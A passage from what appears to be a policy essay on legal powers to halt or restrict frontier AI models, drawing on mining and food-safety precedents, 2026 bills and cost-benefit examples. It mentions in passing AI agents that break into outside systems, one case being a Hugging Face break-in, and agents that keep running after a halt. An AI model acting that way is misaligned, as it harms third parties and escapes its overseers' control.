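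In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. It found the definition of danger specific enough because inspectors had to consider whether a rational person would accept the danger for as long as it took to fix. The Court treated the three lost appeals as evidence that the review procedure worked, but said a pattern of abuse might change its view. This suggests that review can keep such errors from lasting long, although the company had already suffered significant losses by the time it won.

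| Case | What officials could do before a full hearing | What the law required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *North American Cold Storage* (1908) | Destroy food they considered unfit | A damages suit in which the officials had to prove that the food was unfit |
| *Mathews* (1976) | Stop disability benefits | A hearing, court review and full back payment if the worker won |
| *Hodel* (1981) | Halt a dangerous mine | A reply within five days to a request for temporary relief, then a hearing and court review |

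Congress could therefore probably authorise officials to halt an AI model before any hearing, if the law defined the danger clearly and gave the developer a prompt review. But a constitutional procedure can still produce many harmful mistakes.

### Short halts and prompt reviews

A bill proposed in July 2026 follows the same pattern as the mining law. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

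Expiry dates on halt orders protect developers when officials neglect to lift them, but a dangerous model may return to use because officials weren't ready in time. Suppose one halted model in ten is dangerous, and halting a safe one costs society $10 million a day. Suppose also that without expiry dates, officials leave one safe model in five switched off for an extra year. That costs an average of $657 million per halt. With expiry dates, suppose one dangerous model in ten goes back into use. If each of those does $50 billion of damage, the average cost is $500 million per halt.

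Expiry dates are slightly better in this example, but they would be worse if a dangerous model did more than about $66 billion of damage. Legislators could reduce that risk by replacing an expired halt with a milder restriction for a further fixed period, such as limiting the model to vetted users.

The bill's 45-day limit would not have shortened the 18-day halt of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The bill would also require each order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, which might have helped more because the letter Anthropic received gave no details.

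The bill rightly requires less evidence for a short halt than for a long one. Suppose a halt would prevent $3 billion of damage if the model is dangerous and cost $10 million a day if it is safe. A three-day halt is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1 percent, provided three days are enough to check the alarm. The threshold rises to 13 percent for a 45-day halt and 23 percent for a 90-day halt. By this reasoning, 45 days is a long time to halt a model on a preliminary finding.

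Prompt review is one of the few measures that can lower both errors at once. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A safe model again costs society $10 million for each day of a halt, and a dangerous one does $200 million of damage for each day in use. If the review always reaches the right answer, the expected costs are:

| | 30-day review | Five-day review |
|---|---|---|
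| Hold the hearing first | $600 million | $100 million |
| Halt first, then hold the hearing | $270 million | $45 million |

Halting before the hearing is cheaper here because a dangerous model does so much damage. If the damage were small enough, holding the hearing first would be cheaper. A faster review lowers the expected cost under either rule, provided it is as accurate as the slower one. If the five-day review wrongly cleared one dangerous model in 20, and nobody noticed for a year, its expected cost would rise by $365 million. It would then cost $410 million with the halt first, which is more than the slower review, and $465 million with the hearing first, which is still less than the slower review.

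Rules that set deadlines for reviewing a halt should also say what happens if officials miss them. In *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), as summarised by ELR, the Interior Secretary failed to answer a halted mining company within the required five days, and the court decided that further appeals to the department would be futile. According to the opinion, the halt was unnecessary because the landslide that prompted it had not moved in four years. The West Virginia Code has a stronger remedy for delay. The halt expires if officials don't hold a conference at or near the mine within 24 hours, unless the parties waive the conference in writing.

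### Narrower limits

When the company in the Chicago case refused to hand over the poultry, officials shut down its whole warehouse, which held about $2 million of other goods. The Supreme Court said this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, inspectors can halt only the dangerous part of a mine, and they must give the operator time to fix a violation that poses no imminent danger.

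For an AI model, officials could block some kinds of request, limit the number of users or stop new sales while letting existing customers keep using it. Kaivanto suggests that the AI equivalent of a pollution limit is a limit on how far a model may spread across countries and uses. He adds that regulators must estimate the cost of each combination of measures separately, because one measure can change the effect of another. For example, officials might restrict a model to security teams and also block requests about hacking. Either measure could be sensible alone, but together they would remove most of the model's value to the only people allowed to use it.

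An order can be only as narrow as the developer's controls allow, which is why the June 2026 order cut off everyone even though it was aimed at foreigners. A second bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would address part of this problem. It would require leading developers to build the technical ability to slow or suspend their models as well as shut them down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

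Narrow limits fail if officials misjudge where the danger lies or if users get around them. Officials may also impose them more readily because each one does less harm. If a wrongful limit does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful halt but officials impose 20 times as many, the total harm from false positives doubles.

Even a full halt is sometimes not enough. Stopping work at a mine does not make an unstable dam safe, so the mining law requires officials to order further steps if the halt won't remove the danger. After halting a model, officials might similarly need the developer to shut down agents still running on other companies' computers, or to warn people whose systems those agents had entered.

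### Paying for wrongful halts

A developer that expects compensation for a mistaken halt has less reason to hold back a useful model for fear of one. Compensation may also help a start-up survive a halt that would otherwise bankrupt it, but it doesn't restore what customers lost during the halt.

Compensation is hard to set at the right level. In the earlier example of a customer who switches to a slightly worse rival during a halt, the developer loses $60 in profit, but the rival gains $60, and society loses only $20. If the agency had to pay the developer's $60 from its own budget, it would treat halts as three times as costly as they are. Paying from a separate public fund would reduce chilling without making the agency too reluctant to act.

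Somebody also has to decide which halts were wrongful. The 1908 rule, under which officials had to prove the danger afterwards, would be hard to meet for AI because a successful halt prevents the disaster that would have proved them right, so the government might pay for many justified halts. A fixed payment for each day of any halt would remove the need to decide whether it was wrongful, but it would also reward the makers of dangerous models. Legislators could limit this by denying payment to developers who had hidden test results or refused an easy fix.

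The mining law in the U.S. Code provides a more modest remedy, allowing officials and courts to order either side to pay the other's legal costs. This makes it easier for a small company to challenge a halt, but doesn't compensate the company for lost business.

### Do reporting duties have a downside?

Officials will make fewer mistakes of both kinds if they know more about the models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that ignorance about AI's risks is a reason to pass some rules sooner. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify delaying substantive rules, but think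 it strengthens the case for process rules because those rules produce knowledge.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals, including registers of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

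Their best argument for making risk documentation compulsory is that companies have a reason not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help the company's opponents win a lawsuit. A developer that must document its risks can't protect itself by staying silent, and a court could compare its documents with those of its competitors.

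They also claim that process rules often have a "lack of substantial downside". Their example is a duty to register any model whose training exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing. At worst, they say, some companies would do unnecessary paperwork, which is negligible compared with the risks of AI. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly say that a federal reporting rule, which the government proposed and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

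But Casper and colleagues compare the paperwork with all AI risk, when they should compare it with only the risk that registration would remove, which is none if nobody reads the register. An agency with staff to investigate only 100 incident reports a year may learn less if it receives 10,000, because the serious ones are harder to find.

Some of the 15 goals also require far more work than sending an email, because outside assessors need access to an unreleased model and the developer may have to wait for their findings. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that even the voluntary federal review can take up to 30 days. That review happens before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, so the public may wait longer.

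Process duties can also turn into substantive ones. Casper and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that any later restrictions would come from policymakers persuaded by the new information. That answer is good if officials have to explain their decisions in public, but weaker if they act in private, as when the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 even though the testing scheme was voluntary. The claim that process duties have little downside is therefore convincing for registers and incident reports, but much less so for assessments that developers must complete before release.

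### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock build a strategy around such duties and call it radical optionality. They argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. That means hiring experts, collecting information from developers, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and helping companies guard their models against theft. All this takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will start too late.

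They oppose detailed rules today because governments have been bad at predicting technology. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because legislators may need many months to change a figure in a statute.

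Winter and Bullock's strategy is "radical" because they want governments to spend almost unlimited money and effort on it. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless could still be justified. At those odds, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if success would prevent more than $20 billion of losses, which is plausible for a catastrophe. The argument applies only to measures that do no harm when they fail, and Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive ones.

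More capacity, such as better staff and information, is a poor answer to a fast-moving danger if officials still lack the legal power to order a halt. Before a halt can take effect, officials must notice the danger, decide what to do and have the power to do it, and the developer must carry out the order. Suppose noticing takes 20 days, deciding takes 10, getting the legal power takes 180 because Congress has to pass a law, and carrying out the order takes one. Better staff and information might halve the time needed to notice and decide, which would save 15 of the 211 days, while having the law already in force would save 180.

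Winter and Bullock point out that Congress is slow, with only 27 bills becoming law in 2023. They still leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, because a government could use them to punish its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials abused powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime. They admit that a real emergency might call for the same kind of swift action, and that preparation might no longer be enough if serious dangers appeared.

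Their worry is reasonable, but officials can act even without a dedicated power, as they did when they used export controls in June 2026. A statute with clear triggers, short time limits and court review might leave less room for abuse than improvisation does.

Winter and Bullock also support "if-then" rules, which take effect only after a specified event. A limited power to halt AI could be written as such a rule, and the FRONTIER Act moves toward this approach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as mainly a way to make AI development more visible through published information, independent audits and incident reports, with an emergency power added.

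### Why sandboxes suit applications better than general models

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product for a limited time and on a small scale while the regulator watches. The small scale limits the damage from a false negative. Kaivanto points out that the regulator and the company can also learn how much loss each error would cause during the trial, and change the product or the rules accordingly.

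A limited trial works best for an AI application with a known purpose. Suppose a bank tests a tool that assesses loan applications on 1,000 customers. The regulator can count the people the tool wrongly refuses and the bad loans it approves, and can ask the bank to correct these errors before the tool reaches a million customers.

Kaivanto thinks general-purpose models don't fit this approach, because their uses are too open-ended for a regulator to estimate the cost of either error. Careless users will make mistakes, criminals will look for harmful uses, and some people will combine a model with other tools in ways its developer never considered. Some models also run on users' own computers and spread easily across borders, so a trial may not stay small.

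A small trial of a general model can reveal common faults, even if the regulator can't estimate the harm from every possible misuse. But limiting the number of users doesn't reliably limit the damage, since one capable criminal might be enough to cause a disaster. It also wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the AI agents responsible had no public users.

### Who should decide?

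People who bear different losses will set different thresholds for halting the same model. If failing to halt a harmful model is ten times as bad as halting a safe one, society should halt the model when the probability of harm is above 9 percent. An official who would take the full blame for a disaster, but bear only a tenth of the loss from a wrongful halt, would halt it at 1 percent. A developer that bears the whole loss from a halt, but only a tenth of the loss from a disaster, would wait until the probability reached 50 percent.

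Officials won't always lean towards caution. The Boeing case suggests that they may also fear a backlash from the people a halt would visibly hurt. A halt is more visible when it withdraws a model that millions of people already use than when it blocks one that hasn't been released. The bias towards caution is therefore likely to be stronger before a release than after it, which is a reason to give developers a quick appeal against a blocked release.

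Hiring experts can improve officials' judgement but also introduce biases. Winter and Bullock note that the UK government gave its AI Security Institute a performance target for recruiting researchers from leading AI companies. They suggest the United States could keep a reserve of private-sector experts to advise it in an emergency. Those experts would understand the models, but some might own shares in the company under investigation or work for a rival.

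Outside advice can have the same problem. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. Officials need to know about such ties, even though they don't make the advice wrong.

Winter and Bullock would have Congress and the White House oversee regulators to guard against overzealous intervention. That would help against an agency that exceeded its instructions, but White House oversight offers no protection if political pressure to intervene comes from the president. Judges are better placed to resist that pressure, although they would need technical help to assess the evidence.

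The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary would decide after consulting the director of national intelligence and the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. Consultation may bring in better information, but requiring several officials to agree would mostly reduce wrongful interventions by increasing wrongful inaction.

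Suppose two officials judge independently, and each would wrongly halt 20 percent of safe models and miss 20 percent of dangerous ones. If both must agree to a halt, they will wrongly halt 4 percent of safe models and miss 36 percent of dangerous ones. If either can order a halt alone, they will wrongly halt 36 percent of safe models and miss 4 percent of dangerous ones. Legislators could combine the two rules by letting one official order a halt of a few days and requiring a judge's approval to extend it. Most dangerous models would then be halted quickly, and most mistaken halts would be short. The benefit would be smaller if the official and the judge relied on the same flawed report.

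OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing training runs suggests that developers can act faster than any official. But a company that loses money from every pause will tend to demand too much evidence of danger before pausing. Winter and Bullock add that an industry group has no legal power to make a reckless member follow its standards. A developer should therefore be free to stop its own model at once, but it shouldn't make the final decision on whether to continue after a serious alarm.
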